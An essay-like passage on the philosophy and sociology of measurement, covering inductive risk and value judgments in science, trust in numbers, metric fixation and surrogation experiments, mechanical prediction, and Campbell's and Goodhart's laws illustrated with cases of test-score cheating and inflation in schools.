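If selling a toxic drug is 99 times as bad as destroying a safe one, the manufacturer should be more than 99% sure the drug is safe before selling it. If selling defective buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, being 80% sure the buckles are good is enough. Evidence determines the probability that the drug is safe, but no experiment on the drug can determine how many destroyed batches are as bad as one poisoning.

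Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists do not have to accept or reject anything. They can report *p* and leave *A* and *B* to whoever makes the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey reasoned that a scientific law has so many possible applications that no scientist could weigh the consequences of error in all of them. Rudner had anticipated this sort of reply, arguing that to report a probability of 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.95, which requires another value judgment. This argument seems less convincing than Rudner's original one, since a scientist can give a range instead of a single figure, and a small error in the range will often make no difference to what anyone should do.

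Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, raises the more practical difficulty that value judgments can enter before anybody has a probability to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and gave another group none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups of experts re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how much cancer there was. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needless regulation, while one who counts them as clear may leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

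Jeffrey's supporters could say that the pathologists should mark doubtful slides as doubtful and carry the uncertainty through to the final result. Douglas answers that scientists often don't know how large the uncertainty is. Epidemiologists, for example, rely on death certificates, which are known to be unreliable for some rare cancers, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they are wrong. This problem especially affects metrics, because most of them require someone to decide whether each case belongs in a category.

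Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, thinks that Rudner was mistaken because most scientific hypotheses, such as those about the spin of an electron, have no foreseeable consequences for human life. Norton adds that when there are consequences, scientists weigh them as members of society and not as scientists. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, defend the value-free ideal differently. They regard it as an ideal for reaching objective knowledge, so an ethical consideration can conflict with it without refuting it, just as nobody refutes the ideal of a just society by showing that such a society would not have the most powerful economy.

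These replies may successfully defend the ideal for much of physics, but they help less with metrics, which people usually build to make decisions. Somebody has to weigh the two errors in the dioxin study, whether or not that person is acting as a scientist. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht accept that people have to choose between ideals when they conflict. Douglas's argument is also about science that guides decisions, particularly public policy.

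Some philosophers accept the argument from inductive risk but deny that it threatens objectivity. On their view, a report is objective if it is free of distortions introduced by the reporter. Keeping values out is only a means to this, and values sometimes help, because they lead scientists to demand more evidence when a mistake would be terrible. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They reportedly put the chance at no more than one in three million, which would have been reassuring in almost any other experiment, but not in this one.

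This works for the atomic test because the physicists could keep calculating or call it off. A pathologist, however, has to label every slide. Demanding more evidence before calling a slide cancerous means accepting less before calling it clear, so the pathologist cannot raise both standards without better evidence, and values do push the result in one direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence themselves. A pathologist may be cautious about doubtful slides, but may not record a tumour because stricter regulation would be welcome. This limit is hard to enforce. A scientist who picks a statistical model because it is unlikely to lead to the mistake they most fear may be reasonably cautious or may have settled the result in advance.

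### From kilograms to unemployment

The belief that numbers are free of value judgment is most plausible for physical quantities, and mostly right about them. Scientists used to define the kilogram by a metal cylinder kept near Paris, but in 2019 they switched to a constant of physics because they wanted a more stable standard. They didn't have to decide what makes a life go well. Neither does defining a food calorie, which is roughly the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius, require a standard of goodness. The argument about mixed claims therefore doesn't apply to these quantities. Inductive risk can still affect how carefully people should measure mass, since a pharmacist weighing a dangerous drug needs a more accurate scale than a grocer weighing potatoes, but it doesn't affect what mass is.

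Using a quantity as a proxy for something like health introduces a value judgment. "This meal contains 400 calories" only states a quantity, but "Meals with fewer calories are better for people's health" is a mixed claim, one that combines fact and value. It is false for someone who is dangerously underweight.

Unemployment is harder to classify. Statisticians usually count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Suppose a town has 950 people in work, 50 looking for work, and 50 who want a job but have given up looking. The unemployment rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If the people who gave up also count, it is 100 out of 1,050, or about 9.5%. An economist forecasting wages can test which rate predicts them better, without any view about fairness. But someone who uses the rate to say how many people the economy is failing needs a view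 of when being out of work is involuntary, and Alexandrova regards that question as partly normative. The same figure can therefore appear in both mixed and unmixed claims.

Inflation is similar. Calculating that the price of a fixed basket of goods has risen by 3%, from £100 to £103, is arithmetic. But economists often want to know how much more money people need to stay as well off as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julian Reiss argues that consumer price indices rest on the assumption that if a consumer prefers one bundle of goods to another, that bundle is better for them. If a new tax doubles the price of cigarettes, a smoker who has wanted to quit for years may finally do so. Judged by the smoker's past purchases, the tax has made them worse off, but they may well disagree.

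### Alexandrova's three rules

If some measures require value judgments, it matters how people make those judgments. Alexandrova warns of two dangers. One is *inattention*, when researchers do not notice the value judgments they are making. A Treasury economist once told a British civil servant that "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" The other is *imposition*, when researchers apply a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject. If economists measure a nation's well-being only by its balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, citizens who also care about kindness, trust or justice can legitimately object. Alexandrova proposes three rules to guard against both.

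The first rule is to identify and state the values that a measure presupposes. Sometimes one sentence is enough, such as saying that the study takes well-being to be a favourable ratio of positive to negative emotions. Researchers should also acknowledge that there are alternatives and that the disagreement is partly about values, not just convenience. The values are harder to identify when a measure has no theory behind it. Researchers have built indices of child well-being from infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics, usually without defining child well-being. Nagel also wanted researchers to declare their values, but he warned that people are unaware of many of their own assumptions, and he relied more on criticism from other scientists to expose them.

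The next rule is to check whether a result holds under every conception in dispute. If it does, researchers do not have to choose between them. For example, a good measure of child well-being might capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people, which all the main theories of well-being would favour. The argument against the strong form therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that any ranking carries a contested judgment. About half of the schools in the lowest band of Progress 8 stayed there after the adjustment for pupils' backgrounds. Their heads have no grounds to complain about the choice between those two measures, though another reasonable measure might give them some.

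When the result depends on the choice, the last rule is to consult the relevant parties. Between 2010 and 2012 the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed list of areas gave a complete picture of well-being, and whether it had the right balance between subjective and objective measures. The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction, a sense of meaning, life expectancy and educational achievement. Alexandrova would go further and hold *deliberative polls*, in which a group hears from experts, discusses the options and tries to agree. The group would include scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who use it and a representative sample of the people it affects. Alexandrova says that a measure that survives this has "procedural objectivity", meaning that the process was transparent, legitimate and hard for any one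 group to hijack. This is more than getting the same result whoever applies the rule.

Alexandrova concedes that such exercises are expensive and difficult and may not achieve much. Holroyd supports consultation but sees a tension in the proposal. A researcher who defines welfare as enjoyment and reports unconditionally that a policy raises welfare imposes that definition on a community that thinks welfare is getting what one wants. Holroyd would therefore use the consultation to choose which conditional claims to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a broader doubt, that there is little reason to expect more reliable theories or better decisions from giving the public authority over science.

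The British consultation also avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is deciding how much weight each item should get. The statisticians dealt with disagreement among experts by including as many items as was practical. That works as long as nobody needs a single ranking, which would require weights. A deliberative poll could settle on a set of weights, but people who had argued for different ones would then have their lives measured by a standard they reject. Alexandrova claims only that the outcome would have some legitimacy and would deserve the trust of those whose views had been heard.

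## Why numbers are trusted more than judgment

Consultations like the British one on well-being are rare. Officials who have to defend a decision more often point to a number and the rule that produced it, even when they know the subject well enough to rely on their own judgment. The best-known explanation is in the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Berman and Hirschman, in *The Sociology of Quantification*, reviewed eight later books on numbers in public life and concluded that citing Porter was probably the closest thing the field had to a common language.

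### Officials under suspicion

Porter argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. People accept the judgment of officials who have enough social status, political support or professional solidarity, but officials who lack these have to make their decisions in a form the public can inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the thesis by calling quantification "a technology of distrust and weakness". A rule protects a weak official because a critic who applies it will reach the same answer, which makes it hard to accuse the official of favouritism.

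Porter compared three groups of experts. The state engineers who planned roads, bridges and railways in nineteenth-century France came from elite schools. They calculated a great deal, and one of them, Jules Dupuit, worked out how to measure a bridge's benefit to the people who cross it. But they treated calculation as an aid to their judgment, and they seldom had to prove to outsiders that they had followed a rule.

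British actuaries, who calculate the risks behind life insurance, openly resisted rules. In 1853 a parliamentary committee asked whether a fixed test could show that an insurance company was sound. Leading actuaries replied that no test could replace the judgment of an experienced actuary.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, was in a weaker position. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs. Railways and electricity companies that stood to lose from a project attacked the Corps's figures, and rival federal agencies counted benefits differently. By 1960 the Corps relied on detailed rules for cost-benefit analysis. In Porter's account, these rules grew out of the political conflict and owed little to economic theory.

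The French engineers probably had the best mathematical training of the three groups, so a lack of skill cannot explain why they did without strict rules. Three cases from different countries and periods can't prove a general law, though, and some powerful governments have also used numbers. Mennicken and Espeland describe how William Petty promoted "political arithmetic" in the seventeenth century as a way to help England colonise Ireland. Porter could reply that his thesis is about rules that bind officials in public. A government that measures land to tax it needs the figures, but doesn't need taxpayers to be able to check them.

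Porter also argues that the habit of relying on numbers spread mainly from government and trade to the natural sciences. This contradicts the common assumption that governments copied the sciences because the sciences were so successful. Instruments such as barometers and chronometers spread largely because trade and administration needed them, and this changed how scientists worked.

Nguyen draws a less flattering lesson from Porter, which is that metrics let administrators avoid responsibility. An administrator who closes a clinic can engage in objectivity laundering by saying that the decision followed from the figures. An outsider can't easily tell whether someone follows a rule to check their own favouritism, to escape blame, or both.

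### Facts from nobody in particular

Distrust explains why officials offer numbers, but not why anyone accepts them. Mary Poovey's history of the "modern fact" suggests an answer. As Nguyen tells it, people once trusted a fact because it came from somebody honest and competent. Later they trusted one because it came from a machine, or from people who followed rules so exactly that it didn't matter who they were.

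Poovey finds an early case of trust in numbers in double-entry bookkeeping, which Nguyen dates to the sixteenth century, although Italian merchants were using it by the fourteenth. A merchant enters every transaction twice. If he buys wool for £100 in cash, he adds £100 to the wool account and subtracts £100 from the cash account. If a clerk writes £10 in one of the two places, the totals no longer match, and anyone who adds them up can see there is an error. But if the merchant opens the books by valuing old stock at £100 when it would fetch only £60, the totals still match. The method catches mistakes in copying and adding, but a reader may easily take matching totals as a sign that the valuations are right too.

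According to Nguyen, Poovey also found that early scientists admired and imitated double-entry bookkeeping. This fits Porter's view that commerce came first.

People sometimes accept figures they cannot check. When Cicero prosecuted Gaius Verres for corruption in 70 BC, he asked the audience to attend to some dull figures meant to show that Verres had made indecent profits from collecting taxes. Mennicken and Espeland note that Cicero's calculations were suspect and that the audience may not have been very numerate, but he evidently expected the figures to persuade them.

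People don't trust every number this way. Berman and Hirschman note that people promptly ignore many of the numbers experts produce, and use others to justify what they would have done anyway. One United Nations office put great effort into human rights indicators that hardly anyone then used. When a number becomes widely used, people tend to stop noticing the choices behind it, and Berman and Hirschman suggest that this may be a measure of the number's success.

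### Metric fixation, surrogation and value capture

Critics have several names for trusting numbers too much, and they mean different things. Muller (2018), in *The Tyranny of Metrics*, calls one of them *metric fixation*. It consists of three beliefs about how to run an organisation:

- It is possible and desirable to replace judgment, which people acquire through experience and talent, with standardised numerical indicators.
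- Publishing those indicators makes an organisation accountable.
- The best way to motivate people is to attach rewards and penalties to their measured performance.

In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, Muller reports finding these beliefs in companies, universities, philanthropies and governments of both American parties. He thinks the word "accountable" helps spread them. In a passage that Barnes & Noble reprints, he observes that the word can mean "responsible" but also "capable of being counted", and that advocates of accountability tend to assume an institution can be responsible only if it can be counted.

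Muller defines metric fixation as "the persistence of these beliefs despite their unintended negative consequences", as quoted in strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*. This makes metric fixation a mistake by definition, so a hospital manager who holds all three beliefs, and whose patients do better as a result, doesn't have it. A critic therefore has to show that the metrics are doing harm before using the term.

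*Surrogation* is the narrower error of treating a measure as if it were the construct it stands for. *Value capture*, Nguyen's term, is a change in what a person wants. They start with a rich goal, encounter a simplified and usually numerical version of it, and adopt that version as their own.

Student evaluations of teaching can produce all of these. A university president who publishes evaluation scores, pays bonuses for them, and thinks they can replace the judgment of department heads has the beliefs that Muller describes. A department head who sees a lecturer's score rise from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 and concludes that the teaching has improved, without considering other explanations, is surrogating. A lecturer who once wanted students to love chemistry and now mainly wants a 4.8 has undergone value capture. That lecturer may still know that a 4.8 isn't the same as good teaching, so value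 capture doesn't require surrogation.

Cheating to raise a score does not show that people mistake the score for what it measures. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) describes lecturers who give higher grades near the end of the semester to get better evaluations. It says that they have surrogated the evaluations for effective teaching, meaning that they treat the scores as if they were effective teaching itself. But the lecturers may simply want to keep their jobs, and their behaviour would look the same either way. To find out whether they have surrogated, somebody would have to learn what they believe about the scores.

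Nguyen compares value capture to what existentialist philosophers called *bad faith*, in which people deceive themselves into thinking they have no choice. Jean-Paul Sartre thought people often do this by following the script of a role, such as parent or police officer. Nguyen thinks people can use a metric in the same way. A lecturer, for example, no longer has to ask what good teaching is, because the evaluation form seems to define it.

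### Experiments on surrogation

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term "surrogation" and tested the idea in two experiments. They drew on the theory of *attribute substitution*, which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager asked whether customers are satisfied, for example, might report the survey score instead. They predicted that managers would make this substitution more often when their pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. Both experiments supported the prediction, perhaps because having several measures reminds people that none of them is the strategy itself.

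This seems to go beyond ordinary self-interest. Choi and colleagues found that participants went on favouring the measure after the financial incentive to raise it had gone, and even when doing so cost them money. Black, Meservy and colleagues later found surrogation among people who knew that a measure existed but had no special reward for raising it.

Jeremiah Bentley's experiments (2019) suggest one way that pay may change beliefs. People first distort their decisions to raise the measure that determines their pay. They then come to believe that the measure drives the outcome, possibly because this spares them the discomfort of acting against their own view. When Bentley let people explain their decisions in writing, they distorted those decisions less and were less likely to adopt this belief.

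Akinyele tested whether an organisation's culture matters too. Eighty people recruited online read a short business case and made decisions as the company's managers. For half of them the company valued control, and for the other half it valued flexibility. Within each half, some received fixed pay and others performance pay. Performance pay increased surrogation, but the company's culture made no significant difference. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture.

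Managers may surrogate less if they choose the strategy themselves. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found this effect in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement*, a 2013 follow-up. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not have the same effect.

Brain scans also provide some evidence. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. A survey score may be easier to think about than customer satisfaction for the same reason that "hammer" is easier to think about than "justice". People who took longer to respond and showed more brain activity were less prone to surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the objective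 it stands for. The researchers see this as support for the view that mental effort reduces surrogation, although people who surrogate less might also differ in other ways.

Some defenders of metrics think these researchers blame the wrong thing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* replies to Tayler and Michael Harris's argument that numbers hijack strategy every day in almost every organisation, comparing such complaints to "blaming speedometers for drunk driving". The experiments partly support this defence, because the amount of surrogation depends on things managers control, such as how many measures determine pay. But a speedometer doesn't make anyone drive worse, whereas simply showing people a measure distorted their decisions in the study by Black and colleagues.

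### Choosing between numbers and words

Numbers can also gain influence without anyone confusing them with something else or earning a bonus. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In most of them, participants chose between two options, each better in one respect and worse in another. The researchers randomly varied which respect they described with a number and which with words or pictures.

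In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was 95% likely to advance in the company and 70% likely to stay, while the other was 80% likely to advance and 90% likely to stay. Some participants saw both likelihoods as percentages, some saw both in words, and the rest saw one of each. The researchers told participants which percentage each phrase stood for, such as "almost certain" for 95%, so that everyone had the same information.

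| Described with a number | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, so people made about the same choices whether they saw only numbers or only words. Mixing the two shifted their choices, always toward whatever had the number. Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*.

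The effect also appeared when money was at stake. In another experiment, 1,000 people each hired an online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question the worker got right. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and an angles game, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. The candidate who was better at maths got 66.5% of the choices when the maths score was a number, and 54.5% when the angles score was a number. Maths scores were the better guide to trivia scores, so people who saw the angles score as a number earned about 6% less. The largest effect in the main experiments came from a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans, who decided which of two environmental charities would receive a real dollar. The charity with the better score for accountability and finance got 56.0% of the choices when that score was a number, and 25.9% when it was a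 bar.

Chang and colleagues think this happens largely because numbers are easy to compare. They tested this by asking people to choose between two proposals for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw scores that were easy to compare, 75/100 and 25/100. Others saw the same proportions in a harder form, 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, the more beneficial park got 84.1% of the choices when benefit was given as a number and 75.0% when efficiency was. With the hard scores it got 72.7% and 78.4%, so putting a number on benefit no longer helped that park and may have hurt it. This suggests that people don't simply defer to anything numerical.

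In the charity experiment, people who felt comfortable with numbers showed the effect more strongly than people who didn't, but their actual skill with numbers made no clear difference. This also suggests that the feeling of ease matters.

These results explain why numbers carry weight, but they don't show that people think numbers are free of value judgment. A participant could believe that every score in the study rested on debatable values and still favor the one that was easier to compare. In a related experiment about restaurants, people did not regard cost as more important when it appeared as a number. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people also find numbers more trustworthy.

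The bias could still matter for disputes about values, because the things organisations describe in words are often the hardest to measure. A parent may see a school's exam results as a score but read about its pupils' happiness in an inspector's paragraph. The experiments suggest that this parent will give exams more weight than if both were scores or both were paragraphs. Turning happiness into a score might correct this, but somebody would then have to decide what to count as happiness.

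### When more weight on numbers makes sense

Giving a number more weight is not always a bias, since it may simply contain better information. If two measures of the same quantity have independent errors with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ (a standard deviation is a typical size of error), the most accurate weighted average gives the first a weight of

*s*₂² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

Suppose an employer measures applicants' ability with a test that is typically off by 5 points and an interview that is typically off by 10. The test should get a weight of 100/125, or 0.8, so an employer who relies mostly on the test is weighing the evidence correctly. A difference in accuracy can't explain the choice between the two engineers, because the words and percentages in that case gave the same information.

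Employers may have a different reason to favour well-measured things when they set pay. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) considers a manager who knows more than the employer about how each decision will affect the measures. A chief executive, for instance, may know which cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would be profitable and how much each would raise the company's environmental score. Strong incentives encourage the executive to use this knowledge, but if the score is a poor measure, they also encourage cuts that raise it cheaply and achieve little. The best contract therefore shifts weight from what the employer measures badly to what it measures well. An employer who follows this advice may care a great deal about emissions and still pay little for reducing them, so an outsider who inferred the company's priorities from its bonus scheme would be wrong.

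### What rules do better than judgment

The officials Porter describes adopted rules to protect themselves, but the rules also benefit the public. If a town allocates public housing by a fixed points system, a housing officer can't move a cousin to the front of the queue without breaking the rule. The public benefits from this procedural objectivity even if the rule isn't neutral, as with the indexing of American social security payments.

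A fixed rule also gives outsiders something to test. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the hospital algorithm's bias because it gave every patient a score, which they could compare with later illness. The same bias might have been harder to find if doctors had chosen patients one by one without recording their reasons. Here procedural objectivity helps people check whether a claim is true, but only if they can see the scores and the outcomes.

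The strongest argument for numbers is that they often lead to more accurate predictions. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about a person, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. A clinician can weigh the information about the person in their head, or somebody can put it into a fixed formula, which researchers call *mechanical prediction*. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found almost none in which the clinicians did better.

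Later research produced largely similar results. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the experts'. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experience did not remove the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interview information, which many people would expect to help.

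Consistency is part of the explanation. A doctor may judge the same file differently on different days, while a formula gives the same result each time. The weights also matter, because a formula with bad weights is consistently wrong, but the formulas in these studies usually had weights that fitted past cases. So the evidence supports the claim that these formulas are objective in the sense of being true to the facts, and procedural objectivity, which means applying the same rules to every case, helps make them so.

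Meehl recognised an exception that psychologists now call the *broken-leg problem*. If a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and someone who overrules the formula whenever a case feels special may lose the advantage it gave them.

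Rules also work better for some subjects than for others. Nguyen thinks that large-scale measurement is most useful when the thing measured is stable across contexts, people can count it mechanically and no value decision is involved. The effects of antibiotics nearly meet these conditions, because the drugs work in much the same way in most human bodies and a laboratory can check whether the bacteria have gone. Wine does not meet them, because a wine that is wonderful with roast chicken may be dull with steak. Professional tasters therefore score wines without food, which makes the scores more consistent but leaves out what many people most enjoy about wine.

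Studies of mechanical prediction avoid most such disputes because the researchers fix the outcome in advance. In a study of parole, the researchers count how often a formula and a group of experts each correctly predict who will reoffend. The result can show a parole board which method to use for that prediction. The board still has to decide how much risk to accept, and whether to also consider what a prisoner deserves or how a release would affect the victim.

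## Campbell's law and what it does and does not show

A formula that predicts reoffending may work less well once prisoners know what is in it. If taking a course lowers a prisoner's predicted risk, prisoners with no interest in the course may sign up, and attendance will then predict reoffending less well. The American social psychologist Donald Campbell described the general problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to find out whether government programmes work.

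According to *Campbell's law*, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called this two laws, though people usually cite it as one. The first is that the indicator becomes less accurate, and the second is that the activity it measures gets worse. Either can happen without the other. If police officers leave some burglaries out of the records but investigate crimes as they always did, the statistics become less accurate but the policing doesn't get worse. A school that cuts music to make time for maths may still have accurate maths scores, but its pupils get a narrower education.

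### Campbell's cases

Campbell compared votes with census figures in Chicago. Officials guarded the voting process with elaborate precautions and the census with few, yet people in the region distrusted the vote totals and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always affected who got jobs, money and power, which gave people a reason to tamper with them. Hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

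Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solve. Suppose a department records 100 burglaries and solves 20, a rate of 20%. If officers fail to record 20 of the unsolved complaints, the rate rises to 25%. If instead a burglar they have already caught confesses to 15 of the unsolved burglaries, it rises to 35%. Neither method requires the police to catch anyone else. Campbell took both examples from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's research. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. Trading lighter sentences for confessions therefore corrupted criminal justice as well as the statistics.

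Other targets distorted people's work without anyone lying. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff rushed their interviews. When it judged them by how many people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

Soviet factories had the same trouble with production goals. Before planners set them, the weight, number and monetary value of a factory's products were all useful summaries of its productivity. But a nail factory with a weight target made its largest nails, and one with a target for the number of items made its smallest. A target for monetary value encouraged factories to keep making a single product, because retooling would interrupt production. The country ended up with too much of some goods and too little of others.

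In Texarkana, private contractors who taught children who had fallen behind were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. By that definition they had done nothing wrong, so anyone who objected had to say that the score was only a proxy for what the pupils were supposed to learn. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but lost much of their value when the score became the goal.

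Campbell's last case was the Vietnam War. Early American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and unbelievably high. The American military therefore introduced the "body count", which included only bodies left on the battlefield. It was more conservative and easier to check, but commanders also began to use it to evaluate units, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. The more objective procedure did not prevent the count from being distorted, partly because guerrillas could be of almost any age and either sex, which left room for doubt about who counted as an enemy.

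Campbell blamed this pressure for Lieutenant William Calley's part in the 1968 massacre at My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. This is his most speculative claim, since the paper offers no evidence about Calley's motives.

### Goodhart, Lucas and Strathern

People often treat Campbell's law as another name for *Goodhart's law*, but the British economist Charles Goodhart began with a problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country tended to pick the one with the most stable relationship to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

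At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he recalls this as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. The remark concerns the relationship between two quantities, so a central bank could measure the money supply perfectly and still find that it no longer predicted inflation.

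The *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, rests on a theory of why such relationships fail. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy changes their behaviour. Suppose firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes general inflation for higher demand for its own goods:

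output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If firms expect 2% inflation, output will be 1% above trend in a year when inflation reaches 4%. An economist who sees this pattern in past data might advise the government to aim for 4% inflation every year. But firms will come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation will fall to zero, and output will return to its trend, even though nobody has cheated or falsified anything. Goodhart thinks his law captures the core of the Lucas critique but is more general, because it also covers the authorities. For example, a regulator who wants to report a success may overlook signs that somebody has manipulated the results.

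The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the growth of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's example was the 2.1, an upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps employers tell them apart, even if every student has earned it.

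Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) point out in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that all these ideas were fairly specific at first, and that people have since used Goodhart's law so broadly that its meaning is unclear. The differences between the ideas matter when testing them against evidence. Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is false if even one measure remains a good measure after becoming a target. Campbell wrote only that corruption becomes more likely as people rely more on an indicator, which allows for exceptions.

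### Cheating and inflated scores

Campbell described the evidence in the 1976 paper as "predominantly anecdotal". Researchers have since tested the same ideas with much more data, especially from schools.

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every pupil's answer to each question on a standard test from 1993 to 2000. If a teacher changes pupils' answers, scores should jump that year and then rise very little, or even fall, the next. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes and calculated

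score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

where a rank of 0.95 means a bigger gain than 95% of classes. A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores about 1.71. If its second rank is 0.60, as might happen with a talented teacher, it scores only 1.06.

Jacob and Levitt also looked for suspicious answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that missed easy questions and got hard ones right. In classes that were unlikely to have cheated, these patterns were almost uncorrelated with unusual jumps in scores. Where both were extreme, cheating was a much better explanation than chance. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The school system then let them retest some classes under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected, while the others kept their gains.

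Chicago also offered a test of whether higher stakes lead to more corruption. From 1996 the city put schools with low scores on probation and stopped promoting pupils in certain grades who failed to reach a minimum score. The usual rate of cheating was 1.1% by Jacob and Levitt's strictest definition. In classes whose previous scores were one standard deviation below average, probation raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65, so the two together roughly doubled it. The rate did not change significantly in classes equally far above average, where few pupils or schools were at risk. This is close to what Campbell predicted, although even under pressure the great majority of teachers don't seem to have cheated in this way.

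Scores can also become misleading without cheating. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the state's own test, which Texas used to judge pupils, teachers and schools, with a national test that had no consequences for them. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On the national test they rose by only 0.13 for White pupils and 0.15 for other pupils. The gap between these groups also appeared to be closing on the state test, but the national results did not confirm this.

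Less than half of the reported improvement in reading therefore showed up on the national test. The rest may still reflect real learning, because the tests may cover different skills. Nor was the programme clearly a failure, since Texas fourth-graders improved in maths by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend. They gained even more on the state test. Klein and colleagues worked at RAND, an American research organisation, where another team had recently praised Texas's results on the national test. Both reports could be right, because pupils could have learned more while their state scores exaggerated how much, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treats the reports as in direct conflict.

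### Targets that helped

The economist David Deming and colleagues followed Texas pupils into adulthood to find out whether they had benefited from school accountability. As they explain in Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, the state rated each high school mainly by the share of pupils who passed its tests, and it raised the required pass rates over time, so a school could be safe one year and close to a threshold the next. The researchers compared pupils who attended the same school in safe years with those who attended when it risked a "Low-Performing" rating or had a chance of a "Recognized" one. The effects were largest for pupils who had failed a test in eighth grade.

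| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade test | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School with a chance of "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | about +$300 | −$748 |

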